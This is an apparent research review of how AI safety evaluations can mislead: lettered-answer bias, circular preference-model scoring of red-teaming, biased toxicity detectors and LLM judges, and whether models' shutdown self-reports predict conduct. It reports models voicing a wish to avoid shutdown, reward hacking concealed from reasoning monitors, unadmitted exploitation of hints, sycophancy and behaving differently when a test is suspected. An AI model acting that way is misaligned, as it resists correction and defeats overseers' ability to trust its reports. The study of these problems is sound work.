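Wording can exaggerate the effect of training even without lettered answers. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave four versions of Olmo 3 7B thousands of requests, such as choosing a random popular butterfly. They counted a model as having a preference on a request if it gave the same answer in more than 65 percent of 30 tries. The share of requests with a preference rose from 17.8 percent in the base model to 51.5 percent after reinforcement learning. They then put each request into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday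 invitation. The share with a preference that persisted after this change rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 percent. Training seemed to nearly triple the number of preferences when each request had a single wording, but most of the new ones depended on that wording. The model-written sets have many differently worded questions in each category, which gives some protection against this problem, but nearly all of them ask for a letter.

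### Other ways to get an answer

The simplest way to correct for a model's preference for a particular letter is to ask each question several times with the answers in different positions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) moved each answer through all four positions and added up its log-probabilities. A constant preference for a letter then adds the same amount to every answer's total and cancels out. In the two-answer model above, the average of c + b and c − b is c. The method works less well if the preference changes with the order of the answers.

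In the same study, further training on a corpus called ChemPile partly undid the models' ability to answer with a single letter. The researchers therefore switched to a question in ordinary language and scored how the models completed a sentence naming the best option. If they had kept the single-letter format, they might have mistaken the loss of that ability for a change in the models' values.

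Another option is to score the text of each answer instead of its letter. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) did this, adjusting for length, because its models had not been trained to follow instructions. It cites earlier findings that the letter a model gives the highest probability often differs from the answer it writes out, and that the mismatch is worse in models that follow instructions poorly. Scoring the text avoids this mismatch, but an answer in common words may then score higher than one in unusual words, regardless of the question.

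*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) added a person's earlier questionnaire answers to the prompt. This concentrated the models' probability on "yes" and "no", which makes base and tuned versions easier to compare. But the earlier answers also contain information about what kind of person is responding, and the models used it. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B predicted the person's next answer correctly 64.1 percent of the time, compared with 48.8 percent for the base version. A difference between the two versions' answers may therefore reflect how well each imitates the respondent.

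Hägele and colleagues also removed the answer options from the questions about AI risk and let models reply freely. This left no answer key, so they measured how much a model's replies varied in meaning. The replies varied more on questions where the models reasoned longer. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently almost every time, so it is hard to conclude that the model has a settled preference on the subject.

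## What do toxicity classifiers and preference models measure when they score answers?

Free-form answers avoid the problems of lettered options, but a person or a program has to score them. In their red-teaming study, Ganguli and colleagues scored each attack with an automatic harmlessness score and with the attackers' own ratings of their success. The two measures conflict on the study's best-known finding, that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The harmlessness score shows this trend, but the attackers' ratings show no clear trend with size. The paper's abstract reports the trend without mentioning that only the automatic score shows it. Models with rejection sampling were particularly hard to attack by both measures.

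### A score that was also the training target

The harmlessness score comes from a preference model trained on the attackers' choices of the more harmful answer. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the score reflects what the attackers took it to mean. Each conversation gets the score of its worst answer, though averaging the scores instead made little difference.

The RLHF models were trained to maximise this same kind of score, so good scores mainly show that the training succeeded in raising them. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they expected this "by design". Rejection sampling has the same problem because it keeps only the two answers out of sixteen that the preference model scores highest. The plain and prompted models were not optimised for the score.

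This circularity could even produce a trend with model size, because each RLHF model was trained against a preference model of its own size. If the researchers graded every conversation with the 52B preference model, then only the largest RLHF model was trained against its own grader. If they graded each model with a preference model of matching size, then the scores for different sizes came from different graders. The trend may still be real, since a larger preference model is probably a better measure of harm and could have trained the larger policy better, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish this.

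The preference model also learned from a narrow set of answers, since its red-teaming data came from the 17,739 attacks on the prompted 52B model, which writes differently from an RLHF model. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model's accuracy fell across helpfulness comparisons from three stages of their project. It predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74 percent of the time for answers from the initial model, 70 percent for rejection sampling and 67 percent for RLHF models, although it had trained on all three. It was therefore least accurate on the models whose improvement it was supposed to measure, though much of the drop is probably because better answers are harder to tell apart.

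### What selection does to a score

A simple model shows how much rejection sampling can inflate a score. Suppose that scores and real harmlessness both follow a normal distribution, that we measure each in standard deviations from its average, and that the correlation between them is ρ. Among sixteen random answers, the highest score is on average 1.77 and the second highest 1.28, so the two answers that the worker sees average about 1.53. The expected gain in real harmlessness is smaller:

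real gain = ρ × gain in score

With a correlation of 0.5, the real gain is about 0.76, half of what the score indicates. The other half is luck, since some answers are selected only because the preference model happened to overrate them. Without selection, overrated and underrated answers cancel out. The score therefore overstates the quality of the model with rejection sampling but not that of the plain model, even if the preference model is equally accurate on both.

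The figure of 0.5 is an assumption. Ganguli and colleagues found that attacks the attackers rated highly tended to have low harmlessness scores, but scores varied widely among attacks with the same rating. In this model, selection still helps whenever the correlation is positive, which is consistent with the difficulty the attackers had with these language models.

Reinforcement learning could inflate the score more than rejection sampling, which can only choose among sixteen answers that the prompted model would write anyway. Reinforcement learning can make a model write answers that it almost never wrote before, if the preference model scores them too highly. A correlation measured on ordinary answers might then no longer hold.

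### How far can the attackers' ratings be trusted?

The attackers' ratings are free of this circularity, but people often disagreed about what counted as a success. In a follow-up, three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks, half on the prompted 52B model and half on the RLHF model of that size. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

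κ = (P_observed − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Among the attacker and the three reviewers, it was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and the rest as failure. Without the attacker's rating, it was 0.55. If 35 percent of these attacks succeeded, as in the study as a whole, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed about 77 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent by chance.

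Some of the disagreement probably comes from attackers judging their own work. Others had to judge things they knew little about, such as whether instructions for making a weapon would work. The preference model has the same weakness because it learned from the same people's choices.

Random disagreement in the ratings is unlikely to have hidden a large trend with model size. Each RLHF model faced more than 2,200 attacks, enough for most of the noise to average out, although a small group of workers made most of the attacks, so the data are less informative than the count suggests. A shift in workers' standards would be harder to detect. After several refusals, a worker might count a mildly rude reply as a success, which would make a well-defended model look as weak as a poorly defended one. Controlling for each worker's skill wouldn't remove this effect, because the effect depends on the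 model. Reviewers who didn't know which model they were reading could have tested for it by rating attacks on all three sizes of RLHF model, but the follow-up covered only the largest.

### Evasive answers

Ganguli and colleagues note that the rejection-sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive. An evasive answer gives an attacker little useful information, so a high harmlessness score is correct, but that score doesn't measure how well the model handles a difficult request.

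Bai and colleagues trace the problem to how they collected their data. In the attack conversations, workers chose the more harmful answer and the conversation continued from there, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a good response to someone pursuing a harmful aim. The preference model learned to score harmful answers low, but not to score a thoughtful refusal above "I can't answer that". The researchers had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it.

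At an earlier stage of the project, the RLHF model's scores on attack prompts were already near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its scores on requests for help were well inside that range. The preference model had been trained on very few answers that harmless, so it had little basis for ranking them. Small differences in score between two models that both refuse most attacks therefore mean very little.

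### Evidence that the scores track harm

The scores still reflect harmfulness to some extent. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, an independent collection of conversations in which people had labelled a chatbot's replies as harmful or harmless. The harmful replies scored significantly lower. This is a useful check because the replies came from different chatbots, and the labels from different people, than those in the preference models' training data. It shows that the preference models can tell harmful replies from harmless ones on average, but ranking language models that rarely give harmful replies is harder.

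The preference models also chose the better answer in 86 percent of a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where people averaged 75 percent. Their few confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the preference model strongly favored a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors over an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The crowdworkers who supplied its training data had a similar weakness and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

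In the red-teaming study, the trend with model size remained after a regression controlled for differences between attackers. The researchers also predicted each measure while holding the other constant, and the main results held. This implies that the scores of RLHF models rose with size even among attacks that the workers had rated as equally successful. The score may reflect differences in harm that are too small to show up in a five-point rating, or it may be higher for a way of writing that the larger RLHF models had learned. Controlling for differences between attackers cannot distinguish these explanations, because both concern the scorer.

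### Training on one scorer and grading with another

A second scorer can help reveal when a policy is exploiting errors in the first. Bai and colleagues trained two preference models, each on half of their preference data, then trained policies against the first and graded them with the second. The two models' scores were nearly the same early in training. In the main example, they began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples, with the first model's scores higher. From then on, part of the apparent progress came from exploiting errors specific to the first model.

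Comparing scores from the two preference models can miss errors that the models share, as Bai and colleagues point out. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, so if the workers preferred fluent but false answers, both models would probably score such answers highly. The gap between the scores is therefore best read as a lower limit on how much training inflated the scores.

Human comparisons are a stricter test of a preference model's scores. If the scores are accurate, a model that gains two points should beat its starting version 88 percent of the time. Crowdworkers who compared snapshots from RLHF training found large improvements, but the sizes did not match the predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the policy's answers drifting away from those the preference model had learned to score.

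If Ganguli and colleagues had graded the models in their red-teaming study with a held-out scorer of this kind, they would have avoided the most direct form of circularity. They published their attacks, so other researchers can still rescore the conversations with a model that was not used in the training.

### Toxicity detectors and polite answers

The toxicity tests of 2021 and 2022 avoided this circularity, because nobody had trained the models to score well on the detectors. A toxicity detector is a classifier trained on online comments that people have labelled, and it measures something narrower than harm. OpenAI used Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Anthropic used Detoxify, an open-source detector.

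In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They describe both false positives and false negatives. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs, but missed hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognize. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

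*How AI Fails* (2025) tested toxic-bert, a detector from the same developer as Detoxify, on texts in two dialects. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard English. The average identity-hate score was almost nine times as high for African American English. Some of the gap could come from differences in the texts' topics. The Anthropic researchers also chose a version of Detoxify trained on data meant to reduce bias against identity groups, so these figures may overstate that version's errors.

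Detoxify's scores agreed well with Perspective's on the sentence openings in the test, with a correlation of 0.83. This agreement is less reassuring because Detoxify was trained on data released by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, so the two detectors could easily share the same errors.

Scoring errors distort a comparison between models when they affect some models more than others, which can happen when training changes how a model writes. Suppose a user asks for help cheating an elderly relative out of money. One model calls the user a disgusting thief, and another politely explains how to do it. A classifier designed to detect insults would probably rate the first answer as far more toxic, although only the second would help anyone do harm. Both RLHF and the HHH prompt make a model more polite, so a fall in toxicity overstates the gain in safety if the polite answers still help with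 harmful requests.

Polite refusals can also cause the opposite error, because a refusal often has to name what it refuses. It may mention a minority group or repeat the user's offensive phrase to object to it. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective labelled replies opposing hate speech as hateful. A model that explains its refusals could therefore receive a higher toxicity score than one that changes the subject. Researchers would have to read a sample of answers to learn which error is larger in a given comparison. OpenAI's human ratings supported its Perspective results in the two conditions they covered, which makes those results more credible.

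Perspective's scores also changed over time as Jigsaw retrained it, and the versions weren't numbered. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49 percent, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. If a base model is scored one year and a tuned model the next, their scores may differ only because Perspective changed. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the early measurements with it.

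### Language models as judges

Most newer safety tests use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, given the request. A capable judge can follow what an answer says, so it should recognize that a politely worded fraud plan is harmful. But tuned models tend to open refusals with an apology, and some judges have learned to treat apologies as a sign of safety.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which of two versions of an answer was safer, with ties allowed. The versions differed only in an added apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. In a more realistic test, with answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers moved its win rate by at most 15 points. The effect also varied by judge: Command R penalised apologies, while Command R Plus was almost unaffected by them. A judge could agree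 closely with human raters and still be influenced by such cues.

Later judge models are often better. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added short fixed passages before or after answers to test whether eight judges would change their verdicts. Most rarely did. Adding a token refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer made GPT-4o-mini reverse about a fifth of its correct verdicts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed almost none. GPT-4o-mini made about a tenth as many errors when the researchers gave it a stricter grading prompt with an instruction to ignore tone. Whether a language model judges well can therefore depend on which model is used and how its instructions are worded.

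For comparisons between base and RLHF models, the main risk is that a judge makes more mistakes on one of them. In this invented example, both models are equally harmful, but the judge misses more harmful answers from the tuned model because they begin with an apology:

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are harmful | 30% | 30% |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 95% | 75% |
| Harmless answers the judge flags by mistake | 5% | 5% |
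| Harmful answers according to the judge | 32% | 26% |

Training appears to have reduced harm by six points. Errors that affect models unequally can create a difference where none exists, while errors that affect all models equally only shrink a real one. A six-point error could not explain why Olmo 3's unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 39 percent to 3 percent after SFT, but it could easily produce the difference of less than one point between the SFT checkpoint and the final one.

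Judges' accuracy varies with the model they are judging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on answers from four models under attack. On direct requests, one judge was right about 45 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for a larger Gemma model, where guessing would give 50. These figures don't measure accuracy across all answers, because people had labelled only those that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. On these harder cases, the judges did about as well as guessing, and sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

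The same audit found the selection effect in reverse. One attack generates many answers and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate when scored by the automatic judge and the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. With enough tries, an attacker will find an answer that the judge wrongly labels harmful, just as rejection sampling finds answers that a preference model wrongly scores as safe.

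Judges' reliability also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges and found them more reliable on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give any, while the others rated most of it safe. Switching judges could therefore reverse the verdict on a model whose training had made it more willing to give advice.

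In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) kept the behavior of AI agents fixed and reworded the safety policy that the LLM judge applied. Rewording that preserved the meaning changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the variation between identical runs. The agents act through software tools, so the figure may not carry over to chat. A larger judge changed no more verdicts after such rewording than between identical runs. Even so, 31 percent of all its changed verdicts followed meaning-preserving rewording in clear-cut cases, where the wording should not matter.

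Narrow questions also help judges score answers reliably. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the judge had a summary of the unsafe answer and only had to decide whether the model had given it. The judge agreed with one human annotator on 95 percent of 100 examples and with another on 96 percent, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. *SciIntBench* (2026) gave two judges specific rules about research misconduct, and they agreed with each other on 96.3 percent of decisions. Their agreement fell to 92.4 percent when the request was covert, and a human audit of 1,000 answers also found covert requests the hardest to judge.

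With human labels for a sample of answers, researchers can correct a judge's totals. If the judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For the tuned model in the table, this gives (0.26 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05), or 30 percent, which is the correct figure. The sample has to include answers that the judge labeled safe, because researchers can't otherwise estimate how many harmful answers it missed. They also need a separate sample for each model, since a judge that detects 95 percent of a base model's harmful answers may detect far fewer of a tuned model's once training has made them polite.

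## Do a model's statements about itself show how it would act?

Readers can check a judge's verdict on a harmful answer by reading the answer themselves. An answer about shutdown is harder to check, because the model describes what it would do and the test ends before it could act. Perez and colleagues found that models with more RLHF more often expressed a wish to avoid shutdown. Even with flawless questions, this finding would show that a disposition to avoid shutdown grows with training only if the answer means the same thing in a base model as in an RLHF model, and if models that give the answer would act accordingly.

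### What an answer about shutdown can mean

Suppose a model answers yes when a researcher asks whether it would prefer to keep running. The answer may be a prediction of how the text would continue, since the text so far looks like a conversation with an AI and the model's training data includes plenty of fiction in which AIs try to stay alive. It may also be a style of answer that the model learned because annotators liked how it sounded. The third possibility, and the only one that would be dangerous in itself, is that the answer reflects a tendency that also governs what the model does when it has software tools and somebody tries to switch it off.

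A base model's yes is most naturally a prediction, because a base model has no fixed speaker. As Perez noted, its score is an average over the characters it might produce, which we can write as

P(yes) = Σ P(speaker | prompt) × P(yes | speaker)

In an invented example, a yes-or-no question about shutdown could be answered by either of two speakers. One is a plain software tool, which says yes 10 percent of the time, and the other is an AI with a personality, which says yes 80 percent of the time. If the base model gives the AI with a personality a 70 percent chance of being the speaker, it says yes 59 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8). If training raises that 70 percent to 90, the figure becomes 73 percent. Training has made the AI with a personality more likely to be the speaker without changing how either speaker answers, but on a chart the increase would look like a growing wish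 to survive.

The base model's score therefore depends largely on which speakers the prompt leads it to imitate, while the tuned model's score depends mostly on what one speaker says. The difference between the two scores doesn't measure a change in any single quantity.

This doesn't make the tuned model's answer harmless. When a model works as an agent, its actions are also text it generates, so a model that has settled on a self-preserving character may go on to act as that character. That is the best reason to take the answers seriously, but it assumes that the model shows the same character when it answers a questionnaire and when it acts. The extrapolation to Microsoft's Bing chatbot made the same assumption.

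A learned style could raise or lower a model's score on a shutdown questionnaire. Annotators might prefer a model that says it hopes to stay available to help people, or one that says it has no hopes. Maczan found that tuned models answer questions about themselves with "I'm just an AI" far more often than base models do. Two companies with different preferences could produce models with scores at opposite extremes, and the difference would mostly reflect the style each model had learned. Later researchers have also built situations in which a model can act against a shutdown, and those results are more direct evidence of how a model would act.

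### Stable answers, unrelated behavior

Psychologists have long compared what people say about themselves with what they do, and several groups have now done the same with language models. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few such studies that include base models. It gave two standard questionnaires to six small base models and the tuned version of each. One questionnaire covers the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other covers self-regulation, which means self-control and the steady pursuit of goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and three temperatures.

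The tuned models described themselves as about 1.5 standard deviations more open, about half a standard deviation more agreeable, and about one standard deviation less neurotic. Their answers varied significantly less on five of the six traits. The paper gives this reduction as 40 to 45 percent in the introduction but 60 to 66 percent beside a chart.

The tuned models' self-reported traits also correlated with each other much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on self-regulation also scored higher on conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and extraversion, and lower on neuroticism. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliably linked to self-regulation.

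A coherent profile looks like evidence of a personality, but a habit of flattering self-description would produce the same pattern. Calm, open, friendly and self-controlled are all pleasant things to say about oneself. Suppose every trait score is the sum of f, which is how favorably the model describes itself on that occasion, and some random noise e. The correlation between any two traits is then

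r = Var(f) / ( Var(f) + Var(e) )

When neuroticism is reverse-scored, every pair of traits correlates, and the correlations get stronger as the answers get less noisy. Training that only made the answers less random would therefore make the profile look more human. The noise in base models' answers may have nothing to do with personality, since base models often fail to use a rating scale sensibly, as Weeber and colleagues found with hiring decisions.

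Han and colleagues then tested the behavior of twelve tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To measure risk-taking, they told each model that some of 32 cards carried a penalty and had it choose how many to turn over. To measure sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion, and recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy and whether it paired certain social groups with unpleasant words.

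Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, with 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

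The researchers also told the models to be agreeable. This strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how readily they gave way to the user. If a single character determined both what the models said about themselves and how they acted, the instruction should have changed both.

The study is weaker evidence than its title suggests, for two reasons. The researchers mostly looked for links across repeated runs of the same model, and training had made those runs more alike. A correlation is hard to detect when one of the two quantities barely varies. If r is the correlation over the full range of self-reports, and u is the remaining fraction of their standard deviation, then under the usual assumptions the observed correlation is

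r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.28 when the spread of scores is halved. Some links between models' statements about themselves and their behavior could therefore exist but be hard to detect.

The other weakness, which matters more for the early comparisons, is that Han and colleagues gave the behavioral tasks only to tuned models, on the grounds that those have steadier profiles. The study therefore can't show whether self-reports predicted behavior better or worse before the training. It does show that training can make a model's self-description more consistent without making it a good guide to what the model does.

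### Asking about a specific action

Another problem is that the questionnaire measures broad traits, which predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes up this objection to the team's own earlier work and is the best reply so far to those who dismiss self-reports altogether.

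The study used 11 models to compare the Big Five with the theory of planned behavior, in which attitudes, social expectations and a sense of control lead to an intention, which leads to an action. Questions based on this theory name the action and the setting. For example, a Big Five item asks whether the respondent is generally cautious, while a planned-behavior item asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

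In the easiest condition, the questions and the task were in the same conversation, so the model could see its own answers when it acted. Nothing in the prompt told it to be consistent. The specific questions predicted its behavior well here, with an average correlation of 0.40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.07 on the same tasks.

The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The table gives the average correlations, and the last column shows how well a model's behavior in one setup matched its behavior in the other:

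| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in the two setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence ratings) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The sycophancy result did not hold up because the questionnaire had been influencing the models' behavior. Models that rate a policy tend to adopt it, and they behaved differently when they could no longer see the questions. Their statements stayed fairly steady, with a correlation of 0.59 between setups, so a researcher who checked only whether the statements were consistent would have missed the change in behavior.

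A rough calculation shows how much of the failure comes from unsteady behavior. In the standard theory of measurement, two unreliable measures can't correlate more strongly than

r_max = √(reliability of self-report × reliability of behavior)

If we treat the consistency between setups as the reliability, the correlation between self-reports and behavior can be at most √(0.81 × 0.45), or about 0.60, for honesty. The observed correlation was 0.53, so the self-reports predicted honesty nearly as well as they could have. For sycophancy the maximum is zero, because the behavior was too unstable for any questionnaire to predict. These limits are approximate because the figures are averages over models and the two setups differ by design.

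The implicit-bias result is odder, because models that more strongly declared an intention to sort words without bias went on to give more stereotyped pairings. Their self-reports do predict behavior, but in the opposite direction. If answers about shutdown followed the same pattern, a model's assurance that it would accept shutdown would be evidence that it might resist. Nothing in the study suggests that they do, but the result shows that a self-report can correlate reliably with behavior and still be false.

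Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall when the conversations were separate. The correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14 for the large Qwen model that had done best in the earlier study. It was already −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when everything was in one conversation.

Giving the model a definite speaker did not make its self-reports a better guide to its behavior either. The researchers had each model play 30 described characters, which made its self-reports more consistent in three quarters of the cases. But no model regained a link between self-reports and behavior that it had lost, and for honesty the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A base model's lack of a fixed speaker is therefore only part of the problem.

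Questions about shutdown are more specific than "are you cautious?", so they may still predict behavior even though the Big Five didn't. But they seldom describe the particular setting in which the model would have to act. The model would also be acting in a different conversation, and for most models in this study, the link between answers and behavior didn't hold across conversations.

### From one occasion to another, or from one model to another?

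Kocielnik and colleagues measured whether a model acts differently when it describes itself differently. The early comparisons are valid only if a model that reports more of a trait than another model also shows more of it, which can be false even when each model's self-ratings predict its own behavior. Suppose a model rates its own boldness from 2 to 4 on different runs and turns over 10 to 20 cards, always more when the rating is higher. After training, it rates itself from 4 to 6 but still turns over 10 to 20 cards. The ratings predict behavior perfectly both before and after training, but someone who compared only the ratings would conclude that training had made the model bolder.

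Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, come closer to the comparison that matters because they compare 25 models. They took statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness and rewrote them as claims about the advice a chatbot gives. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that an upset person try to do so. They had a language model use 155 such statements to write scenarios in which a user with two possible courses of action asks for advice. They kept the 2,262 scenarios that three reviewers all approved.

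Each model rated its agreement with the statements and answered every scenario 20 times in its own words. Another language model classified each answer as one of the two actions, a much easier task than judging harm, and its labels matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked. The comparison used only scenarios on which people disagreed, meaning that fewer than seven of ten annotators chose the same action. In other scenarios, a model might depart from its usual tendency because one answer was plainly right.

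All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In one case, a user had five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and had not yet checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, even though every annotator preferred waiting.

The impulsiveness result is weaker evidence than it seems, because self-ratings and advice were measured on different scales. A rating below 4 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of recommendations. If the scenarios made the impulsive option attractive, a fairly careful adviser could still choose it more than half the time. Ranking the models on each measure gives better evidence, because rankings don't depend on where either scale has its middle. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict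 which of them would show more of a trait in their advice. Comparing a base model's answers about shutdown with an RLHF model's relies on the same kind of ranking.

Advising a user still differs from a model taking an action itself, and the researchers told the models to commit to one option, which they might not do unprompted. But the test was unusually close to what the models had been asked about, since they said what they would recommend and then made recommendations. In a questionnaire about shutdown, models have to predict their behavior in a situation much less like answering a question.

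### When training changes the report

RLHF can create a gap between what a model says about itself and how it acts. If a model claims that it would accept oversight, the claim can earn a good score from the preference model whether or not the model would later behave that way. Training could still produce matching conduct.

During its work on the Gemini models, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning in a training run. Reward hacking means earning the reward without solving the task as intended. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's work on the Gemini models.

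During training, hacking-related words became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of reward hacks in which the model didn't mention the shortcut rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 open (mentioned in its reasoning) and 11 silent. If the total rises in line with the signs in the solutions, there are 126 at the end, 80 open and 46 silent. Counting only the open shortcuts would show a 10 percent fall, although the total rose by 26 percent. Searching the reasoning for suspicious words would show an even larger fall.

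In a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, talk of hacking stayed about level, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in talk. The cause of the increase in hacking is less clear. Reinforcement learning can teach shortcuts without such a penalty, so the penalty may have only concealed an increase that would have happened anyway.

The episode shows that training pressure on a model's words can make its account of itself look better while its conduct gets worse. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. By the same mechanism, RLHF could lower or raise a model's stated power-seeking without a matching change in its conduct. However, the episode involved written reasoning about a coding task rather than answers to a questionnaire, and RLHF in 2022 did not include the particular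 mistake made in this episode.

Training can also make reports more accurate. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first fine-tuned one model to admit when a hint had influenced it. They then gave models questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer, and used reinforcement learning to reward that answer.

| | Ordinary model | Model trained to admit the hint |
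|---|---|---|
| Admits the influence of hints after reinforcement learning | 10% | 94% |
| Answers that are undetected reward hacks | 88% | 6% |

According to Siegel and Turpin's summary in *Beyond the Black Box*, all the models learned to exploit the hints, but they differed in whether they said so. A comparison based on the models' own accounts would have made the more honest model look worse. The same could happen with shutdown if training had only made one model franker about a tendency that both share.

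### Does the model think it is taking a test?

Recent models often identify a conversation as a possible test, which is another reason their statements may not match their actions. A question about whether they would resist shutdown is especially easy to recognize as a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that examines models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

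Only some of a model's suspicion that it is being tested appears in its written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an attempt to find both the written and unwritten suspicion in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined transcripts of test conversations, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had treated the situation as a test and this had influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

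As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, nobody can subtract its effect from a test score. A natural guess is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Zvi quotes a line from Gemini 4 Argon that fits this guess, in which the model decides against tampering with a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper".

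In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, by contrast, models that reasoned a lot about how the test worked respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. They may have thought the test measured something else, such as finishing the task at all costs. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test helped identify the safer models even though it didn't accurately predict how often they would respect warnings.

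That is some comfort for comparisons between finished models, which probably react to tests in similar ways. It is less help when one of the two is a base model. If the tuned model recognizes the test and the base model doesn't, the difference between their scores is

measured difference = effect of training on the behavior + effect of recognizing the test

A grid of RL steps can't separate the two, because training may increase both.

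A base model can recognize that a text looks like a test because it has read exams, quizzes and papers about testing AI, and its predictions will change accordingly. It may continue a question about shutdown with the answer expected in a safety benchmark, and it could even write a character who remarks that this must be a test. But no part of its training rewarded it for satisfying an evaluator, so there is less reason to expect it to adjust its answer to what the evaluator wants, unless the character it is writing would do so.

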